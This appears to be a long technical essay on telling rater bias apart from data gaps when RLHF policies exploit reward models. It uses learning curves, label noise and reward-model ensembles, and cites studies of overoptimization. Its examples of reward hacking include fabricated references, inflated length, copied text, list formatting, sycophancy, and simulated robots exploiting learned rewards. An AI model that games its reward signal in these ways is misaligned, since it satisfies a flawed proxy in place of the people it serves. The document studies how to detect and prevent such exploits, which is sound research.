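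In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with users' votes as labels. Early in training, the models correctly predicted the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. As training continued, accuracy stayed about level on the pairs won by the longer answer, and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data on the others. The models first learned that longer answers usually win, then slowly learned the exceptions.

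The models' predictions became less correlated with length as the data grew, but they stayed more correlated with it than the votes were. Wang and colleagues take the excess as a sign that the models relied too heavily on style. That is plausible, but even a perfect model would show part of the excess. If voters preferred the longer answer 60% of the time and cared about nothing else, a model that always predicted the likelier winner would pick the longer answer every time. Comparing score advantages with the raters' log-odds avoids this problem.

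Estimating the floor is difficult. Here are two invented curves for an exploit rate, one of which has no floor and the other a floor of 15%:

| Comparisons | $0.6\,(M/1000)^{-0.15}$ | $0.15 + 0.457\,(M/1000)^{-0.232}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 49% | 48% |
| 16,000 | 40% | 39% |
| 64,000 | 32% | 32% |
| 6.4 million | 16% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 15% |

If the developer measures each rate on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer cannot distinguish the two curves using the first four rows. Yet enough data would eliminate the exploit under only one of the curves.

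In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same ambiguity in the curves developers use to plan language model pretraining. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When these curves were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. For an exploit, this would be the range of floors. If that range includes both 0.4 and $-1.4$, the curve can't be used to tell whether the raters are biased.

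Another check is to fit the curve without the largest dataset and see whether it predicts that dataset's result. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding out scales in this way and repeating seeds, because a trend in the errors shows that the slope or floor is changing. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits the formula above to seven data sizes, once using all repetitions and once using their averages, which shows whether the result depends on this choice.

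The formula may also be wrong. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed learning curves across machine learning and concluded that many follow a power law but no single formula describes them all. Performance sometimes gets worse with more data, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves on classification tasks, shows that irregular curves are more common than researchers had thought. In the WorldPM experiment, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which no fit to the earlier data would have predicted.

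### Slow progress with unbiased labels

Researchers replace the raters with a model to see what a learning curve looks like without rater bias. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The preferred response was always the one the gold model scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized against them, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Since the gold model was both the only rater and the intended standard, the rater bias $r_H - r^*$ was zero by construction.

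As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depended on the amount of data.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Selecting outputs with a nearly random reward model leaves an exploit about as common as it was in the starting model, so the exploit's rate can rise with more data simply because the reward model has begun to have an effect. Training four times on the same pairs did not change the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many pairs raised it substantially, so the horizontal axis should count unique pairs.

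Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from it had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from two prompts (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 prompts (300,000 comparisons).

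They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n selection with $n$ up to 8,192. For every training set they recorded the peak, meaning the average gold score at the best value of $n$, measured from the average score without selection. The peak closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

Without label noise, a formula with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation ($R^2$) for all three sizes of reward model. For the smallest model, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), while $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803) and $M$ (0.571) fitted much worse. For the two larger models, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than all three alternatives.

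The theory behind the formula treats optimization as choosing the best of many random draws. Suppose each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $R_i$ for how far response $i$ lies above the mean. With $M$ comparisons, raters see at most $m = 2M$ responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best a policy can do with the labels is to pick the best of these $m$. For any $t > 0$,

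$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max R_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max R_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tR_i}\big] \;=\; m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max R_i] \le \frac{\ln m}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. If only a fraction of the responses suits a given prompt, $m$ is multiplied by that fraction and the bound keeps the same form.

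The bound is close to what a developer could achieve. With $M$ comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and learn their full ranking. Choosing the top response gains about $\sigma\sqrt{\ln 2M}$, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$.

The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for the best of 1,000, and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less than the one before, because draws far above the mean are rare.

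From 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by about 11%. The next tenfold increase, to 3 million, adds about 9%. Doubling its value at 300,000 would take about $8 \times 10^{21}$ comparisons. Such a curve looks flat on a chart with a linear horizontal axis, or when the measurements are noisy. The labels here contain no rater bias, so a curve that looks flat does not prove that the raters are biased.

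A fitted floor would not prove that the learning curve levels off. A power law that levels off at 6.1 matches $\sqrt{\ln M}$ to within about 0.002 from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even though $\sqrt{\ln M}$ grows without limit.

These results measure peak quality, not the rate of a particular exploit, which could disappear much faster or not at all. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted a fixed pool of responses instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, and they name human preferences as a next step. The theory assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which was not exactly true for the prompts they examined, but the formula still fit.

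A developer can use the same method to build a control, by having a gold model that gives made-up references low scores label the developer's own pairs and training a second series of reward models on these labels. To imitate human inconsistency, the gold model can choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response. If more data reduces the exploit with the gold labels but not with the human labels, slow learning is not enough to explain the exploit. If both curves are flat, the human labels are not clearly the cause. It helps to plot the amount of data on a logarithmic axis and report the change per tenfold increase with its uncertainty, because whether a curve looks flat otherwise depends on how the chart is drawn.

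### When the added data misses the exploit

Adding preference pairs does little to close a coverage gap if the new pairs have the same gap. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give an early example with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained small neural networks as reward models on comparisons of robot movements, labeled using each task's true reward, and then trained the robots against the learned rewards. The table gives the robots' success rates, averaged over three seeds.

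| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

The labels were correct, and the rewards learned from the largest datasets predicted at least 93% of held-out comparisons. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction was correlated with success. The network learned to reward that movement without limit, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A developer who saw only the scratching results might have concluded that something was wrong with the labels.

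The developer can plot the learning curve against the number of pairs that show the exploit instead of the total number of pairs. Suppose one pair in 10,000 contains a made-up reference. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons then has about 30 such pairs, and another 2.7 million comparisons would add about 270. The developer could instead collect 270 such pairs from the optimized policy's outputs, using the same raters and instructions, and draw a second learning curve from them. If the exploit's score advantage falls steeply on this curve, the original data had too few such pairs. If it does not, it becomes more likely that the raters are biased or that the reward model cannot learn to distinguish made-up references from real ones.

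### Reward models that cannot learn the distinction

The WorldPM experiment shows how much model size can change a learning curve. On six tests with verifiable answers, including mathematics and coding, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve with more data. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. All three were trained on the same votes, so a developer who had trained only the smallest model could easily have blamed the voters for its lack of improvement.

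Repeating the curve with a larger model from the same family is informative only if the larger model does better. In the experiments of Tien and colleagues, larger networks helped consistently only on the feeding task with the largest dataset, and they did worse on small datasets. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward better on the kinds of movement in its training data but worse on the movements the trained robot made.

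More preference data also cannot make up for information missing from the reward model's input. In a separate experiment on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the food from that input. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the input included everything relevant. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though its own observations did not include the food. A reward model that cannot look up references may have the same problem. Even if raters checked every title and labeled the data correctly, the model would have to predict from the text alone which titles exist. One way to test this is to add lookup results to the reward model's input and draw the curve again.

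### Noisy labels

Random mistakes by raters stretch out a learning curve. If accidental clicks flip a fraction $f$ of the labels, the margin of a nearly even preference is multiplied by $1-2f$, and measuring it equally well takes roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%. In line with this, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that another 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%.

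*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping labels hardly changed the accuracy of reward models but moved their predicted probabilities towards 50%. Label noise can therefore make rater bias look milder than it is, with little change in accuracy.

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels drawn with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of these labels differed from the noiseless ones. The square-root-of-logarithm formula still explained about 95–96% of the variation. They suggest that averaging out the noise would take more data.

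Adding noisy data can even make performance worse. In one of their robot experiments, Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who was inconsistent but had no consistent leaning towards the wrong behaviour. Performance appeared to fall when the number of comparisons rose from 7,140 to 52,326, although the share of wrong labels barely changed (2.7% and 2.9%). They do not establish why, and small networks controlling simulated robots are very different from language models.

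To separate noise from bias, the developer can have several raters label some of the pairs independently. Their disagreement gives an estimate of the noise, and a learning curve based on majority labels should improve faster if noise was the problem. Majority voting would not remove a bias that the raters share. Large public datasets may have both problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve a reward model beyond its starting version, while adding curated pairs did improve it, so the curve was flat because of the quality of the data.

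### Exploits that grow with more data

A rising curve does not prove that raters are biased. The robot that had to reach a target was trained with correct labels, yet its average true reward fell from $-13.3$ with 780 comparisons to $-42.7$ with 52,326. A robot trained on the true reward got $-5.6$. The reward model trained on the larger dataset favoured fast spinning, because speed was slightly correlated with success in the examples.

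Sycophancy in OLMo 3 also grew with the number of preference pairs, because of a confound in where the responses came from. Randomly shuffling the pairs leaves such a confound in every subset, so the developer has to remove it and check whether the curve still rises.

If the score advantage keeps climbing past the log-odds found in the label audit, something besides rater bias must be driving it.

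## Disagreement among reward models at the exploited outputs

A learning curve varies the amount of preference data. In the ensemble test, the developer instead keeps the data fixed and trains several reward models, with different random choices in each run. The developer then checks whether the models' scores differ more on exploited outputs than on ordinary ones.

If reward models give the exploited outputs different scores, the preference data probably left those scores undetermined, which is evidence of too little data. If the scores agree, the cause is unclear. Biased raters would produce agreement, but reward models can also share an error that did not come from the labels.

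### Running the test

The developer trains several reward models, usually three to five, on the same preference data with the same settings. Reward models from different companies are a poor substitute because they may disagree only because their raters had different preferences. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in random choices such as the order of the training pairs. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a different pretrained model.

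The developer then needs two sets of response pairs. The first pairs each exploited output with a clean answer to the same prompt, ideally the same text without the made-up reference list. The second contains pairs of ordinary responses from the starting model.

The exploited outputs should come from optimization against a reward model outside the ensemble. Optimization favours outputs that the reward model in use happens to overrate, so if that model were in the ensemble, its scores would stand out from the others for almost any exploit. The outputs also shouldn't come from a policy that was penalized when the ensemble members disagreed. Such a policy has learned to avoid disagreement, so low disagreement on its outputs is not evidence about the cause of the exploit.

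Raw scores are not comparable across ensemble members, because training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If one member scores the exploited output 5 and the clean answer 4, while another scores them 1 and 0, the members are four points apart on the exploited output, but both prefer it by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that such offsets can inflate measured disagreement even after the developer has put each member's scores on a common overall scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the offsets during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. It is simpler to subtract the clean answer's score from the exploited output's score for each member and compare the differences across members.

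If some members' scores vary more widely than others', the developer can divide each member's score differences by their standard deviation on the ordinary pairs. The spread for a prompt is then the standard deviation of the score advantage across members, and it measures their disagreement. The ordinary pairs used for comparison should have score advantages similar in size to those of the exploited outputs, because any remaining difference in scale produces more spread when the advantage is large.

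It also helps to count how many members score the exploited output higher. Members that give it advantages of 1, 2 and 3 differ in the size of the advantage, but all three would reward the exploit.

Five members give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the members' advantages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the spread runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. Adding prompts does little to narrow this interval if a member that overrates the exploit does so on every prompt.

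### Why too little data should produce disagreement

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same comparisons about equally well but give different scores to responses unlike any in the data. If the exploit falls in a coverage gap, random choices in training can therefore determine whether a particular reward model gives it a high or a low score.

Sampling error is harder to see this way. If every member trains on the same 100 relevant pairs, and most of those labels favour the exploit by chance, every member learns from the same skewed sample. The developer can expose this error by giving each member a different random resample of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, chosen at random for each member. If each member simply estimated a win rate, the spread of their estimates would approximate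 its standard error.

If rater bias is consistent and labels are plentiful, all the reward models in the ensemble should learn nearly the same wrong preference. The table gives hypothetical score advantages for fabricated references in three situations.

| Situation | Advantage in each of five members | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who don't check references, 10,000 relevant pairs | 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
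| No relevant pairs, members extrapolate differently | −0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| No relevant pairs, members extrapolate alike | 0.36, 0.39, 0.40, 0.42, 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The spread of the members' scores distinguishes the second row from the first, which the average could not do, but it doesn't distinguish the third row from the first. Afrin and Shihab prove that analyzing the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

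A large spread doesn't rule out biased raters either. With only 100 relevant pairs from raters who don't check references, reward models trained on resampled data would disagree noticeably, and more labels from the same raters would make them agree on the wrong answer.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

To test how much the pretrained model matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

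The reward models scored outputs on three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts and answers from a helpful assistant, they learned from human comparisons. For news summaries, they learned from a dataset about whether one text follows from another, and scored how well a summary agreed with its source.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries and 69.2% on the assistant's answers, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

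The reward models disagreed on optimized outputs. The table shows the results when one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of $n$ Reddit summaries and the others scored its choice.

| $n$ | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
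| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At $n = 64$, the selected summaries showed a gain of 2.21 over no selection when scored by the model that chose them. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. Some shortfall is inevitable because the choosing model selects partly for its own errors, but this affects both columns equally. The difference of 0.28 between the columns comes from errors that models with the same pretraining share. A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members have the same pretraining, therefore understates how uncertain the scores are.

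Two of the largest reward models ranked the same summary first out of 16 candidates 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

Averaging the scores of the reward models in an ensemble improved the results. When a single 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. For the best of 32 assistant answers, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order.

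Averaging cancels only errors that the ensemble members do not share, so these gains show that part of each model's error was not shared by the others. They give no evidence about rater bias, because the judge was trained on the same human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as a judge. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more decline under reinforcement learning.

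Different pretraining helped most when optimization was strong. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, weakening the KL penalty from $\lambda = 0.1$ to $0.025$ lowered the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for a fine-tuning ensemble, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 for a pretraining ensemble.

### Exploits that the ensembles did not prevent

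Eisenstein and colleagues then found five behaviors that policies acquired during reinforcement learning even when a pretraining ensemble supplied the reward.

On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected ones were lists. By the label audit's arithmetic, equal shares mean that when only one answer in a pair was a list, raters chose it about half the time. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, so a response-source confound is also unlikely. A developer who took the ensemble's agreement as a sign of biased raters would have found almost no evidence of that bias in the labels.

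The labels do not quite rule out a rater preference, though. Policy training used $\lambda = 0.05$, which greatly magnifies small differences in score. If the starting model used lists in 8% of its answers, lists would need a score advantage of only 0.12 for ideal training to raise that to 50%. Raters who preferred lists 53% of the time would produce that advantage, and the shares of lists among preferred and rejected answers would differ by at most one percentage point. Two figures of "roughly 8%" are too imprecise to rule out a difference that small. About 1,100 pairs with a list on only one side would be enough to distinguish 53% from an even split at two standard errors, and the half of the dataset that trained the reward models could contain up to about 3,500 such pairs.

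Eisenstein and colleagues suggest another explanation, that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The reward models would then agree on the exploited outputs even though the preference data did not cover them. A tendency inherited from pretraining could also make them agree, since the five pretrained models had the same design and learned from samples of the same web text.

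The evidence that the reward models agree on lists is indirect, because the researchers measured how often the trained policies wrote lists, not how much the reward models' scores for lists varied. When they trained a separate policy against each of the five reward models, three of the policies came to write lists in about 50% of their outputs.

With the ensemble, the Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Preferred summaries in the training labels were also slightly longer and copied slightly more than rejected ones, so a real rater preference is plausible. Gleave and Irving recount an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a policy that copied the opening sentences. The researchers on that project blamed raters under time pressure, who had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.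 The members of an ensemble trained on such labels would probably all reward copying.

The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The reward models for this task scored only factual consistency, and a summary that states less has fewer claims that could be wrong. Their scores may well have been correct by that measure, but it did not include how informative a summary is. More data would not have helped, and there were no preference labels that could have been biased.

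### How closely disagreement follows error

Gleave and Irving had already measured this relation on ordinary responses, and the results were discouraging. They trained one reward model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels sampled from those probabilities. Because they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure the ensemble's error exactly.

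In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate experiment with human labels, training on the pairs the members disagreed about most worked no better than training on random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model, which Eisenstein and colleagues later tested. Gleave and Irving did not examine optimized outputs, where disagreement may be more informative.

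Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported more favourable results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. As in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a gold model replaced the raters, so there was no rater bias. They trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds. In best-of-$n$ selection with $n$ up to 12,500, the gold score did not decline when they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline.

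When the policy optimized the members' average score during reinforcement learning, the variance among the members almost tripled. The preference data had not changed and nobody had introduced a bias, so this is the pattern to expect when a policy moves toward outputs that the data covers poorly.

When Coste and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels, the variance among reward models was much higher from the start and then rose about 2.5 times. High variance can therefore come from noisy labels, so the developer has to compare the variance at the exploited outputs with the variance on ordinary outputs. With the disagreement penalty, the variance in the noisy setting rose by only about 20%, so such a penalty can hide much of the disagreement that the test relies on.

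An ensemble can fail even when the labels are synthetic. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used a gold model, and policies trained against ensembles of four reward models still over-optimized. The experiment had no rater bias, so the errors must have come from what the reward models had failed to learn. Dai and colleagues think the ensemble members overrated the same unfamiliar responses, but they did not measure this.

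They did measure how much accuracy fell on unfamiliar responses. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the preference data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this model gave practically no probability. A single reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons with supported responses and 58% of those with unsupported ones. A developer can check exploited outputs the same way. If the ensemble agrees but most of the outputs are unsupported, a coverage gap remains a serious possibility.

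Another measurement suggests that disagreement is informative mainly when it is large. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a gold model, changing only the random seed. On ordinary outputs, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). On outputs from a policy trained to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70, meaning that quality tended to be lower where disagreement was greater. The second correlation probably overstates how well disagreement predicts low quality, because the policy earned more reward when the second model scored its output low, and those low scores were often correct.

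Bukharin and colleagues counted disagreement as unusually high when it was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary outputs. Using the same search against public reward models, they found high scores for answers that merely repeated the prompt, contained gibberish or lacked punctuation. Disagreement could expose these weaknesses because they differed from model to model. They acknowledge that their method can miss bad responses that every reward model overrates.

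Disagreement is also not a simple measure of distance from the training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), three reward models disagreed slightly more about policies whose outputs were closer to their training data. The study compared only three policies, so this is weak evidence.

### Acting on the result

If the ensemble members disagree much more on exploited outputs than on matched ordinary pairs, that justifies collecting a few hundred labels on those outputs from the original raters and retraining the ensemble. If the members then converge on a low score for the exploit, the missing data was the problem, but if they converge on a high score, the raters prefer the exploit too.

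If a fine-tuning ensemble agrees on the exploit, the next step is to vary the pretrained model. Estimates of what ensembles cost differ. Coste and colleagues describe fine-tuning several copies of one model as relatively inexpensive, while *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead of ensembles prohibitive for large language models. Pretraining several models from scratch costs far more than the ensembles they discuss, but a developer can fine-tune existing public models from different families, such as Llama and Gemma, on the same comparisons. If these models also agree on the exploit, the developer still cannot tell from their scores whether they learned it from the raters.

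## Why reward models built on similar pretrained models agree on the same mistake

The reward models in an ensemble learn from the same labels and usually start from the same pretrained model. An error from either source ends up in every member. Mixing model families exposes some of these shared errors, but language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

### How a common error makes an ensemble look reliable

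Afrin and Shihab work out how the correlation between the members' errors affects the accuracy of their average and how much they disagree. For a given prompt, member $j$'s error on a response is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared by all members and $u_j$ is specific to member $j$. Errors are measured against the intended standard, so $c$ includes any rater bias the members have learned.

Suppose every member's error has variance $s^2$ across responses, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. Then $c$ has variance $\rho s^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. Averaging $J$ members leaves $c$ untouched and divides the variance of the individual parts by $J$:

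$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{J} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, depends only on the individual parts, because $c$ moves all the scores together. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

With five members and $s^2 = 1$, the formulas give:

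| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The error variance of the ensemble's average and the disagreement among its members always add up to $s^2$, so for a given $s^2$, the ensemble that disagrees least is the least accurate. Five members with a correlation of 0.9 disagree a tenth as much as five independent ones, but their average has more than four times the error variance. Adding members hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only reduce that variance from $0.92s^2$ to $0.90s^2$.

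High disagreement is still a useful warning, because $s^2$ can grow when a policy moves to unfamiliar outputs, but low disagreement is harder to interpret. A developer who sees a disagreement of 0.08 could have the ensemble in the last row of the table, or five independent members with $s^2 = 0.1$, whose average has an error variance of only 0.02. The first ensemble's error variance is 46 times the second's.

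Optimization makes this worse because it favors responses whose average score is too high. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the ensemble overrates the response picked by best-of-$n$ selection by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$ on average, where $v$ is the error variance of the ensemble's average score. This limit excludes any constant that the ensemble adds to every response's score. With $n = 64$, the limit is 1.3 if the members' errors are independent and 2.8 if they have a correlation of 0.9.

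*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem for how quickly averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking. The theorem treats the models as independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs, so their average approaches the mean of that distribution. If every run starts from the same pretrained model and uses the same labels, that mean includes the error those runs share.

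### Why the scores alone cannot reveal it

A cleverer statistic would not solve the problem, and Afrin and Shihab's proof takes only a few lines. For a fixed prompt, write member $j$'s score for response $y$ as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y)$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality by the intended standard and $b_j$ is a constant that does not affect which response wins. Choose any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the responses. Now suppose that the true quality was really $q + h$ and that every member's error was really $e_j - h$. The scores would be

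$$\big(q(y) + h(y)\big) + b_j + \big(e_j(y) - h(y)\big) = r_j(y)$$

Every score is the same as before, and so is anything a developer could calculate from the scores, including their average, minimum and disagreement. The developer therefore can't tell from the scores how much of what the members agree on is quality rather than error.

Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble give made-up references a score advantage of 0.405, when the intended value is $-1.386$. These same scores, all wrong by about 1.79, could come from either raters who never look up references or a gap in the preference data that all five models fill the same way because they share a pretrained model.

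Afrin and Shihab point out that a developer can overcome this limit with an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors are structured. Their own audits used outside measures. The first audit averaged the scores of four public reward models, two built on DeBERTa (an older, smaller language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. It used a reward model built on Llama as a stand-in for true quality. The four averaged models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, although this is probably an underestimate because the Llama-based model's mistakes also count as errors that all four share.

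When the four-member average selected its top-rated response from 32, it overrated its choice by 33–46% less than a single DeBERTa model did. The quality of the choice improved less. Its shortfall from the best available response shrank by 10–16%. The audit can't show whether mixing families caused these gains, because its only two-member ensembles were pairs of DeBERTa models.

The second audit used mathematics problems with known answers, so it did not depend on another reward model. A small language model attempted each of the 120 test problems 32 times and produced at least one correct answer for 37% of them. The average of five reward models picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single model. Five alternatives to the plain average, including using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, did not do clearly better. With so few correct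 answers, the audit could easily have missed a modest difference between methods.

### Values that reward models take from pretraining

The best evidence that a shared error can come from pretraining is a study by Christian and colleagues, which found that reward models built on Llama rank words differently from those built on Gemma. The researchers first examined ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They had each model score a large set of one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They grouped the answers using a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "love").

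Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words. A comparison using a second dictionary found that, on positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

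Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their pretrained models, so these comparisons alone don't establish the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models the reward models were built on. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning.

They also compared the families through an implicit reward. As the closed-form solution for the ideal policy implies, one language model can be treated as the result of optimizing another, with a reward proportional to

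$$\ln \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

This ratio becomes extreme for words that neither model would produce, so the researchers multiplied it by the word's average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally widened with model size, so choosing a larger model from the same family is unlikely to remove the leaning.

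The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The gap shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of it.

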